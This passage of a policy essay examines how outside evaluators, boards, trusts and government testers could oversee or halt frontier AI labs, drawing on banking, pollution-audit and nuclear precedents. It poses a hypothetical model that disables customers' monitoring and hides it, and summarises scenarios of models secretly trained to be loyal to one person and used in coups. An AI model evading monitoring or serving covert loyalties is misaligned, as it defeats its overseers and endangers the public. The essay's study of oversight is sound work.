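OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations currently have no standards, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time. It added that evaluators can ask to speak to staff who are not yet on the approved list, and that they have a way to get official statements about things they have learned informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said the evaluators were getting deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

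OpenAI settled on tighter limits than Anthropic had announced a month earlier, and the lack of standards does not explain this because neither company had one to follow. It explains only why the first agreements would differ. The better defence of OpenAI's limits is that this assessment is a pilot. OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 with broader and deeper access, although they have not finalised the details. If evaluators still need permission to talk to an engineer then, it will be hard to attribute the limits to inexperience.

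Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators and its decision to act voluntarily, but he thinks the company appears to be backing away from Altman's pledge. He also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

### The Forum's minimum conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum, which has written a standard for outside evaluations, published an open letter on 18 September with more than 100 signatories, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) calls on every frontier AI company to embed evaluators, on at least these conditions:

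1. **Independence.** Companies do not own or govern the evaluator, have no other significant business with it, and do not make payment depend on its findings. The evaluator keeps full editorial control.
2. **A range of views.** Companies embed several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree, both with one another and with the company's staff.
3. **Transparency.** Evaluators publish their methods, findings and terms, and can speak to the board directly. Companies can ask for redactions only for a limited time and for a few strong reasons, such as security or privacy.
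4. **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators can reach an unflattering conclusion without fearing a lawsuit or the loss of their funding.
5. **Access.** Evaluators see what the company's senior risk assessors see, and can talk candidly to relevant staff one to one.

Accenture is the hardest evaluator to reconcile with the condition on independence. It has a significant business relationship with Anthropic. In December 2025, the two companies set up a joint business group, and about 30,000 Accenture staff were to be trained on Claude (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is a huge firm with many clients, so it could probably meet this standard and still be reluctant to embarrass a partner whose product its consultants recommend. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its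 own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better than paying Accenture directly.

Donations fund METR, which gets access and free model use from AI companies. It refuses donations made by, or at the direction of, people who work at frontier AI companies. This excludes many potential donors, since many of the people most worried about AI and most able to give money work at those companies. Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned the company down because it thought it could do more good on its own. The refusal suggests some independence, but Goodfire may still expect a better offer.

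Both companies do fairly well on the range of views, since each has several organisations involved. Transparency is more uneven. Transluce can go directly to the board committee and will use the Forum's standard to document the conditions it worked under. But OpenAI can ask it to remove any non-public information, a much broader ground for redaction than the Forum allows. The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is worse. If OpenAI keeps its future frontier models internal, the public would learn nothing about them from Transluce under terms like these.

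An evaluator can also be captured without receiving any money. Transluce needs OpenAI's permission for any extra access now and for the larger assessment in 2027, and an evaluator in this position may soften a criticism to improve its chances of getting permission. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) raises a similar concern about METR, which has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies.

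### Seeing without stopping

These agreements let evaluators see and report problems, but none gives them the authority to pause a training run or delay a release. Judged by the four conditions for a trusted insider, evaluators are in a strong position to learn of a problem but have little power to act on it, and the company can remove them by ending the arrangement. Gyges considers this fatal, arguing that METR is too small and that Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it. Gyges contrasts METR with a bank regulator, whose powers do not depend on the bank's consent.

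METR's first reports after getting its new access show what an evaluator can achieve without such powers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how Anthropic had assessed the danger of AI taking over AI research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This disagreement is useful because the threshold exists to make the company take more care before the risk becomes serious. But the review came out almost four months after 15 July, so it could influence what Anthropic did next but not what it had already done with those models.

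The companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), looked at how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

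Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious, since publishing a faster way to build AI could speed up the race that the evaluators worry about. But the redactions also mean that outsiders have to take much of METR's reasoning on trust. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently. Someone with clearance to see the full evidence, such as a government official or a second evaluator, could check the reasoning without making the evidence public.

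Even with the redactions, the report raised concerns about how close the top companies were to having AI build more powerful AI by itself, and some people in the field called for new regulation, according to NPR. Evaluators can also influence a company in ways that never appear in a report. An evaluator who sits near the safety team can point out a flawed test the day they notice it, and a manager may fix it without anyone having to order a halt. This works well when the company wants to know about its mistakes, but if it is determined to press on, the evaluator can only warn the board, publish what the agreement allows, or leave.

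### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Microsoft did not sign, although its chief executive had publicly supported embedding earlier that month.

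Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes the accord as four layers of oversight. Each company promises to put technical safety controls on its models, have an internal team monitor their safety, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee review whether it is keeping to the accord. The original text gave no dates. On 3 December, after a meeting between the companies and the administration's AI task force, the White House published these deadlines:

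| Deadline | What each company has committed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for its technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum in-house standards for those controls, and try to convene an independent board committee to check that it is keeping to the accord |

The commitments are still voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that they set no date by which the auditors must finish their work. A company could sign a contract on 31 December with a firm that starts in the spring and still meet the deadline. The commitment to hold a board meeting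 is even weaker, since companies only have to aim to hold it.

The accord could still do some good at companies that had no outside evaluators, and its dates at least give journalists and employees something to check. But hiring an auditor is a much smaller commitment than giving one employee-like access, because an auditor could just visit for a week and read documents the company has prepared. Mowshowitz noted that OpenAI presented its November agreements as fulfilling the accord and did not mention Altman's earlier pledge. A company can use a weak public standard as a reason to abandon a stronger private promise, particularly if the government treats the weaker one as enough.

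### Evidence from banks, factories and a nuclear plant

Embedded evaluation of AI is too new to have much of a record, but governments have used inspectors in other industries for decades. Amodei chose banking as his precedent, and an office move in the 1980s provides unusually good evidence about bank supervision. In 1983 the federal office that supervised savings banks in Texas and four nearby states moved from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. Only 11 of its 48 supervisory staff moved with it. The number of examinations in the district fell by about a third in a year, from 261 to 173.

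John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche, economists at the US Federal Reserve, treated the move as a natural experiment in *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, published in 2021. The office had moved for reasons unrelated to the savings banks' behavior, so the loss of supervisors was close to accidental. Kandrac and Schlusche compared the district's savings banks with institutions that had kept their supervisors, and found that the savings banks took more risks, grew faster and failed more often. Texas was also heading for an oil and property crash, which would have ruined some of them even with supervision. The increase in risk-taking is therefore better evidence of the effect of losing supervision than the failures are.

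This is good evidence that people on site can change what a company does, even when the rules stay the same. But those supervisors had government backing and could restrict a bank or help to close it. The study shows what happens when a company loses overseers with real powers, and METR's team at Anthropic has no such powers. The study also suggests that the number of overseers matters, because the Dallas office still had supervisors but not enough of them to keep up.

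The best evidence on payment comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. The state required many polluting plants to have a yearly environmental audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement in a two-year trial of 473 plants, with about half assigned to it at random. They reported the results in 2013 in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

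The researchers made several changes at once at the plants under the new arrangement. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and sent other technicians to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also linked auditors' pay to accuracy. The other plants kept the old system.

The old system produced largely false reports. Auditors recorded that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but repeat measurements found that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants cut their pollution. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding better people.

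The trial cannot show how much each change contributed, because the plants got all of them together. Random assignment and central payment removed the auditor's reason to favor the plant, and the repeat measurements made lying risky. Copying the payment scheme for AI evaluators without the repeat measurements would be a mistake.

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio shows that even independent inspectors on site can miss a serious danger. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every operating plant. Its rules give them access "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", nearly the same access the AI companies promised in September 2026. Davis-Besse's owner did not choose its inspectors, and the commission could shut the plant down.

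In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant found that leaking boric acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid. The hole went through more than six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless-steel lining to hold in the pressure. If the lining had burst, the reactor would have lost cooling water, and the plant would have had to rely on its emergency systems to prevent a meltdown.

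The signs had been building up for years. Rust and boric acid clogged filters inside the reactor building so quickly that workers had to change them every few days instead of about once a month. Inspectors knew about some of the signs but did not see how serious they were together. The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, concluded in 2004 that the commission should have identified or prevented the damage. It found that the commission's inspections and its assessments of the owner had given the commission an inaccurate and incomplete picture. The commission had also considered the owner a good performer, which made warning signs easier to explain away.

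The commission nearly acted in time. In late 2001, after other plants had found cracks in similar parts, its staff drafted an order to shut Davis-Besse by 31 December for an inspection. The owner wanted to wait for a refuelling stop planned for the spring, and the commission let the plant run until mid-February. The commission's inspector general later found that a wish to spare the company expense had strongly influenced the decision, and that the commission seemed to want absolute proof of danger before closing a plant.

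### Who should choose and pay the evaluators

The evidence from Gujarat counts most strongly against letting each AI company choose and pay its own evaluator, as Anthropic does with Accenture. The company's control over who gets paid is a bigger problem than the fact that it pays. Nuclear operators pay most of their regulator's costs through compulsory fees, but they cannot pick a friendlier inspector or stop paying after a bad report. AI companies could likewise pay into a common fund, and a separate body could choose each company's evaluator and set the fee.

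Working without pay from AI companies protects an evaluator's reputation but would be hard to expand. METR already has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and donations can pay for only a limited number of people with the skills to examine a frontier model. The savings banks also show the danger of spreading supervisors too thinly. A fund that charged companies based on their AI spending could grow with the work, and evaluators would not have to find donors unconnected to the companies.

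Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, where many firms could measure chimney emissions. Only a few organisations can assess whether a frontier model is scheming, and several of them already have ties to the companies. The body running the fund could instead keep a list of qualified evaluators and rotate them between companies. A company that rejected an evaluator would have to give a specific security reason, such as evidence that the person was likely to be a spy, so it couldn't reject people for having criticised it.

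It would also need to repeat some of the work. OpenAI's four evaluators are mostly examining different things, so one is unlikely to discover that another has been careless or too lenient. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. A second team could repeat a sample of the first team's tests and read the same evidence without seeing the first team's conclusions. Judgements about misalignment are less clear-cut than pollution readings, and honest evaluators will sometimes disagree, so paying them for accuracy would be risky until there is a reliable way to tell who was right.

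Davis-Besse had independent inspectors with good access and a regulator that could close the plant, so better funding alone would not have prevented its near miss. An agreement with evaluators should also say who has to respond when they raise a serious concern, how quickly, and whether the work stops in the meantime. OpenAI could also apply its 30-minute rule for the most severe internal alerts to serious warnings from outside evaluators.

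## Giving a board or trust the power to stop a company

An embedded evaluator who finds something alarming at OpenAI can take it to a committee of directors. The directors' power to act depends on the company's legal documents and on whether anyone can remove them for using it. OpenAI and Anthropic have both given formal power to people who are supposed to put the public ahead of profit, but in different ways.

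### Writing halt authority into a company

Both companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors have ultimate authority over the business and hire a chief executive to run it. Shareholders normally elect the directors, so a board that halts a profitable product can expect shareholders to replace it. The power to halt will last only if shareholders can't replace the board for using it.

One way to let a board or trust stop a company is to give it a veto over decisions listed in the company's charter or a binding agreement. A veto takes effect immediately, but it covers only the decisions its drafters thought to list. The other way is to let an outside body appoint most of the directors, often by giving it a special share. This covers everything a board can do, but the outside body has to find directors willing to act and then wait for them to do so.

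Access to information is easy to overlook when drafting these rules. A director can generally demand to see company records, but a trustee who is not a director can see only what the governing documents allow. She may therefore hold great power over a company without knowing when to use it.

A safety body's power to stop a company depends on the rules for dismissing its members and amending its governing documents. If the founders can dissolve the body by a vote, it keeps that power only as long as they agree with its decisions. Outsiders can check for such a clause in a public charter but not in a private agreement.

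OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, a legal form that requires directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. This lets directors give up profit for safety but rarely forces them to. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University says the real test will come when the public benefit becomes costly.

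### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023, OpenAI's board had about as much formal power as a board can have. OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit subsidiary. Its directors chose their own successors, and investors had no say in the choice. The six directors were Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the president and board chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Any four could dismiss the chief executive.

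- **Friday 17 November.** Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman over a video call. Their public statement said he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he resigned from the company. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, found out shortly before the public did.
- **Sunday 19 November.** After a weekend of failed talks about Altman's return, the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. He replaced Mira Murati, whom the board had put in the job two days earlier. Within hours, Microsoft announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team.
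- **Monday 20 November.** Staff published a letter threatening to follow the two men to Microsoft, which had assured them there were jobs for everyone, unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. About 500 people had signed by the morning and more than 700 by the end of the day, out of roughly 770. Sutskever was one of them.
- **Tuesday 21 November.** Late that night, OpenAI announced that Altman would return as chief executive under a new board. D'Angelo was the only director who kept his seat.

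### Why the board's power did not hold

The directors had prepared badly. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for the new board, which published a summary in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the old board had acted in a hurry, without warning important stakeholders, holding a full inquiry or letting Altman respond, and had not expected the decision to destabilise the company. The directors also gave staff no concrete example of what Altman had done wrong. Months after Altman returned, Toner gave several examples, including that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

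Staff also had money at stake. Investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to go ahead if the company collapsed. But it is hard to say how much this mattered, because people who were loyal to Altman or thought the board was wrong would have signed the same letter.

The staff's threat to resign was probably so powerful because OpenAI depended on Microsoft. Resigning is risky for staff if they have to find jobs one by one and lose the computing power they need for their work. Microsoft could hire all of them together, already supplied OpenAI's computing power, and had a licence to much of its technology. If the staff had left, the directors could have kept control of the nonprofit but lost nearly everything it controlled.

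The directors may also have made the wrong decision. WilmerHale found that they had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him. But boards sometimes dismiss a chief executive for poor reasons without nearly all the staff threatening to leave, so a mistake alone cannot explain the reversal. If the board had explained its decision more fully, it might have kept the support of Murati and Sutskever, and perhaps of enough staff to make Microsoft's offer less dangerous.

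The case is weaker evidence about whether a board can halt a model than it first appears. Fortune (2026) reported that safety concerns were part of the reason for the dismissal, but WilmerHale attributed it to a breakdown in trust and ruled out concerns about product safety or the pace of development as causes. The board removed a popular person and never tried to stop a training run or a release. Staff might accept a delay to a model more readily than a dismissal, particularly if the board could show them the test results.

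An owner can also get around a board it cannot easily dismiss. When Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it let the company keep an independent board with authority over its social mission. In 2021, Ben & Jerry's said it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied territories. Seven American states then sold pension fund holdings in Unilever worth almost $1 billion, according to Fortune. In 2022, Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company, which kept selling the ice cream there. An AI company could try something similar by licensing a halted model to a partner.

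### OpenAI's arrangement since 2025

OpenAI restructured in October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, in which the Foundation then held about 26% of the shares and Microsoft about 27%. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in their states, negotiated conditions before letting this go ahead. Delaware's statement of no objection contains the main ones:

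- The Foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation. It can require safety measures, up to halting the release of a model, even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits.
- The committee's chair cannot be a director of OpenAI Group but can attend all its board meetings, and receives the information its directors get.
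- The attorney general receives advance notice of significant changes to how OpenAI is governed.

California's memorandum of understanding also covers safety, and OpenAI promised to stay in the state.

These conditions give the committee a real veto. The rule about ignoring shareholders' interests is also much stricter than the balancing normally required of a public benefit corporation. But the committee's power to halt explicitly covers only releases. Because the committee also oversees how OpenAI develops its models, it could argue that pausing a training run is a safety measure it can order too. If OpenAI kept its strongest models for internal use, the committee would have to win that argument before it could stop one of them.

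The committee's independence is also limited. When OpenAI restructured, every Foundation director except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, was also a director of OpenAI Group. Delaware gave OpenAI a year to have at least two Foundation directors, including Kolter, who were not on OpenAI Group's board. Even with two, most of the people entitled to overrule the company's board would also sit on it.

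Kolter is a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, so he should be able to understand a worrying test result without help. In *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter*, an undated conversation with Shlegeris, he said he was more concerned about powerful systems that anyone could use than about those a company used only internally, though he thought this might change. He was speaking for himself and stressed his uncertainty. But a committee is unlikely to stretch its powers to cover internal use if its chair considers internal use the smaller problem. Kolter told the Associated Press in November 2025 that he could not say whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings were confidential.

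### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic relies on the power to appoint directors. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust owns one special share with no right to profits. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus it filed in October, this share lets the trustees elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), citing the final November prospectus, reports that the majority is four of the seven directors, although one of the four seats needs an additional approval.

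The seven co-founders together hold another special share, with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, enough to elect the other three directors. Investors who bought shares in November therefore cannot vote out a board that halts a model. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that the founders lose their special share after 90 days with fewer than three of them in the company that holds it. The trust's share has no expiry date.

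*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the company's prospectus explicitly denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise, and they can choose and remove directors. This role is narrower than the one described in a Wall Street Journal article four days before the prospectus was filed. That article, republished as Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), said the trust could block important decisions under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed.

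The trustees do have a right to some information. The pseudonymous writer loops (2026) found in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that the charter in force before the share offering required Anthropic to notify them before certain actions, including transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Such notice could help against a manoeuvre like Unilever's, but it would not tell them about a bad test result. They would depend on the directors, Anthropic's staff or METR's evaluators for that.

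They might also need help to interpret it. The four current trustees are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. Trustees with this background may be good at standing up to a chief executive, but somebody else will probably have to tell them when to.

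The trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors. Before choosing one, they must notify a board committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, sits on that committee. The trustees have often been slow to fill seats. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, an earlier post on the forum LessWrong, criticized the trust for leaving a board seat empty and not replacing two trustees who had left. One of the five trustee positions was again empty when Anthropic filed its final prospectus.

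It is less clear who can change the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a critique written before the share offering, quoted Anthropic as saying that large enough supermajorities of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic had not published the thresholds, and in early October 2026 the trust agreement was still private. Mowshowitz concluded from the October prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees hold a special class of shares that vote only on limited matters. If he is right, Anthropic's staff could help the founders override the trust by voting, without having to threaten to quit as OpenAI's staff did.

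### Stopping a model that earns a third of revenue

Suppose a company has been selling a model for six months, and the model now brings in a third of the company's revenue. New tests show that the model sometimes disables customers' monitoring and hides what it has done. The chief executive wants to keep selling the model while fixing the problem with an update, but the safety body wants to withdraw the model today.

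At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee could vote within a day to require the withdrawal, and it would need nobody else's agreement if withdrawing a model counts as a safety measure it can require. The company's lawyers might object that the committee can halt a release, but that this release happened six months ago. If executives refused to comply, the committee would need support from the full Foundation board. The board could replace OpenAI Group's directors, who could then replace the chief executive, or it could side with the executives and change the committee's membership. This might take a few days if the directors agreed, but a court fight over the meaning of "release" could last months. Delaware's published conditions set no deadline and do not require the company to take the model down during a dispute.

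Anthropic's trustees could not order a withdrawal themselves, so they would have to persuade the board. The board's safety and risk committee would be the natural place to start. According to KSL, its two members are Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust fills both their seats. If all four trust-elected directors agreed, they could outvote the other three at a meeting the same day.

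An empty seat among the trust's four on the board would change the result. One fell vacant in May 2026 and was still vacant when loops examined the charter in early October. With six directors, the three chosen by the trust could vote to withdraw the model and the other three could vote against withdrawal. Under the charter in force at the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest, so he could have kept the model on sale.

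If the directors refused, the trustees could remove the ones they had elected and appoint others. The rules would also allow this to happen quickly, but few qualified people would join a board at a day's notice to shut down the company's most profitable product, and the trust had left its last vacancy open for more than four months. Meanwhile, the founders could ask employees to help them overrule the trust. The trustees could also object publicly. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary from them, but an annual report would be far too slow for this case, so they would need to issue their own statement.

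Anthropic could probably afford to stop for a while. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz. Losing a third of that would cost $5.6 billion a quarter, or about 5% of the $117 billion Anthropic expects to keep from its November share sales. The company also showed that it can withdraw models from all its customers when it did so in June, after a Commerce Department order left it little choice.

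A longer stop would be much harder. Zinner reports that Anthropic has about $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due within a year. Google still has about $10 billion of conditional financing to provide, and Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Google could tie funding to revenue targets. Google's shares carry no general vote, but neither did Microsoft's investment in OpenAI in 2023. There is no evidence that any supplier has used its contracts to pressure Anthropic. The trustees would still have to consider how suppliers might react before trying to stop a model for a year.

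### How to tell real halt authority from nominal authority

These checks apply to any safety body, including the board committees that companies have promised under the White House Accord, but not to a government's power to halt training.

| What to check | Real authority | Nominal authority |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | The body can order a stop itself | It can only advise, or replace the people who decide |
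| What it can stop | Training, internal use and models already on sale | New releases only |
| What it learns | Staff and outside evaluators send it test results directly | Executives decide what it sees |
| What happens during a dispute | The model stays off until somebody settles the matter | The model keeps running |
| Who can remove its members | Nobody who would lose money from a halt | The chief executive, the founders or the board it oversees |
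| Who can change its powers | The documents are public and make changes slow | A private agreement sets the terms |
| Whether it has enough members | Somebody fills a vacancy within weeks | Seats stay empty, and the chief executive breaks ties |
| Who carries out the order | Named engineers know how to do it and have practised | Nobody has tried |
| Whether the company can survive a halt | It has savings and more than one supplier | One partner can cut off its money or hire its staff |

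OpenAI's committee has a better arrangement than Anthropic's trust for who gives the order, but the trust's members have the advantage of not also sitting on the company's board. For both companies, the most useful next step would be a rehearsal in which the safety body orders the company to take a minor model offline for an hour, without warning the executives, and times how long the shutdown takes. If the engineers who receive the order ask the chief executive for permission first, the safety body does not yet have the power to stop the company.

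## Relying on officials and soldiers to check or refuse

OpenAI's safety committee and Anthropic's trust have no say over other companies or over what a government does with the AI it buys. Two kinds of public servant could cover part of that gap. Expert officials assess models and advise the people who can restrict them. Soldiers, police officers and civil servants may know nothing about AI, but anyone trying to seize power needs their help, and they can refuse to give it.

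### How AI experts get into government

Few civil servants can tell whether a frontier model is dangerous, and most people with that expertise work outside government. Britain mainly hired them directly when it set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, recruiting senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind and offering well above normal civil service pay. American agencies can also borrow people through secondment. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, a university or an eligible nonprofit can lend an employee to a federal agency for up to two years, with a possible extension, and may keep paying some or all of the salary. In a fellowship, an outside organisation selects a specialist and often pays her to work in a congressional office or an agency, usually for a year or two. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Washington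 this way since 1973.

Critics distrust these arrangements because somebody outside government may be paying for them. In October 2023, Politico reported that the Horizon Institute for Public Service was placing AI fellows in Congress and several federal departments, mostly with money from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and one of the grantmaker's founders was married to Anthropic's president. The critics feared that the fellows would shift lawmakers' attention from present harms, such as biased algorithms, to speculative catastrophes, and steer them towards licensing rules that suited the leading companies. Horizon's director replied that the programme did not exist to pursue any particular policy.

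Politico established who paid the fellows but did not show that any of them changed a law to please a funder. Such influence is hard to detect, though, because a funder can get its way by choosing people who already agree with it. Suspicion alone also does damage. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, was among the best-qualified people in the world for a post at the US standards agency's new AI safety institute. But in early 2024, VentureBeat reported that some of the agency's staff had threatened to resign over his expected appointment because they thought his ties to the effective altruism movement would compromise the agency's objectivity.

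The money available for placements is about to grow. Leicht, in *The Flood*, expects many newly rich employees of AI companies to spend on politics, and warns that money flowing through a few visible channels attracts organised opposition. Leicht is writing about campaigns and advocacy, but the warning applies at least as strongly to funding people inside government offices. It would be awkward if Anthropic's shareholders paid for the posts of officials who assess Anthropic's models. An office that takes a fellow can reduce the problem by choosing the person itself, publishing who pays, and barring the funder from discussing the work with the fellow. It would also be better to have several unrelated funders than one.

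Fellows rarely hold key positions. They write memos that other people sign, and they leave when their placements end. They are useful mainly because they make the people who sign the memos harder to fool.

### A testing centre without a permanent head

The US government already has expert officials who test frontier models for safety and capabilities, including before release. Their office began as the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It has no authority to order a halt, so it depends on other officials to act on its results.

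ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article from November, reports that CAISSI's director lost the job in April, within days of starting. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute has filled in since then. By August, the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and members of Congress were asking why. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report directly, though informally, to a White House office.

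Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had earlier relayed an article in The Information, which cited a White House official. According to that article, the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. All the sources are anonymous, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions. But this account and the later one largely agree, even though they come from people with different interests.

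The official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to the White House's decisions on AI. This is a reasonable aim, since a tester has more power if its findings reach the president's advisers the same day instead of being held up in a department. Some people quoted by ABC News thought the move could bring the centre more prominence and money. Critics feared that the White House would alter or suppress findings that the AI industry disliked.

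Suppose CAISSI's testers find, a week before launch, that a model gives a novice real help making a biological weapon. Under a formal chain of command, they send the acting director a written report, which Congress can later request. Under an informal one, a White House aide can call and suggest that the result is too preliminary to write down. The testers might refuse. They know the model well and may be able to reach someone with power, but they have very little protection from removal, and they work at a centre that lost a director within days.

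Publishing reports would help, because they remain available after their authors leave. If CAISI resumed publishing on a fixed timetable, outsiders would at least notice a missing report. Only Congress could give the centre stronger protection, such as a director with a fixed term and a budget the White House could not easily cut. A draft bill from Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would have strengthened and funded the centre. According to Leicht, prominent AI safety groups rejected the draft because it would also have overridden many state laws on AI.

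### The British comparison

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, although most frontier AI companies are American. The British institute has also kept publishing its findings, including a *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025 based on two years of its own tests.

The UK's AI Security Institute has little legal independence. It started as part of a government department, without an act of Parliament to protect it, and relied on companies to give it access to their models voluntarily. In February 2025, ministers changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and said it would not work on bias or free speech. It has been protected mostly because successive governments wanted it to exist.

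Governments can lose interest in having officials check AI for safety. Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, points to the change from Britain's "AI Safety Summit" in 2023 to the "AI Action Summit" in Paris in early 2025, where the US vice-president said he had not come to talk about AI safety. Whittlestone advises finding work that also serves a government's other goals. A team that can measure what AI models do is useful for national security and industrial policy as well as for safety, so a minister with no interest in misalignment may still keep the team, but could drop its safety tests.

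Both institutes also depend on what companies show them. A government tester with no legal right of entry may never see a model that a company keeps for internal use. That tester is in a worse position to check such models than METR is at Anthropic.

### Why a seizure of power needs cooperation

Expert officials are little use if the government itself is the danger. The older safeguard is that nobody can take or hold power alone. Armies need soldiers, governments need civil servants and economies need workers, so even a dictator depends on many people's cooperation. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts from this dependence. It argues that mature democracies rarely face even attempted coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A general who wants to seize power has to ask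 colleagues for help, and any of them might report him.

If AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, a leader would no longer need their cooperation. Forethought describes several ways this could happen. A president could insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, and a military rushing to buy them might not settle what they should do when an order is illegal. The head of an AI company could secretly train its models to be loyal to him personally and to pass this loyalty on to later models, including ones used in weapons. Or a few people could keep the best hacking tools for themselves and use them to take over robots that others command.

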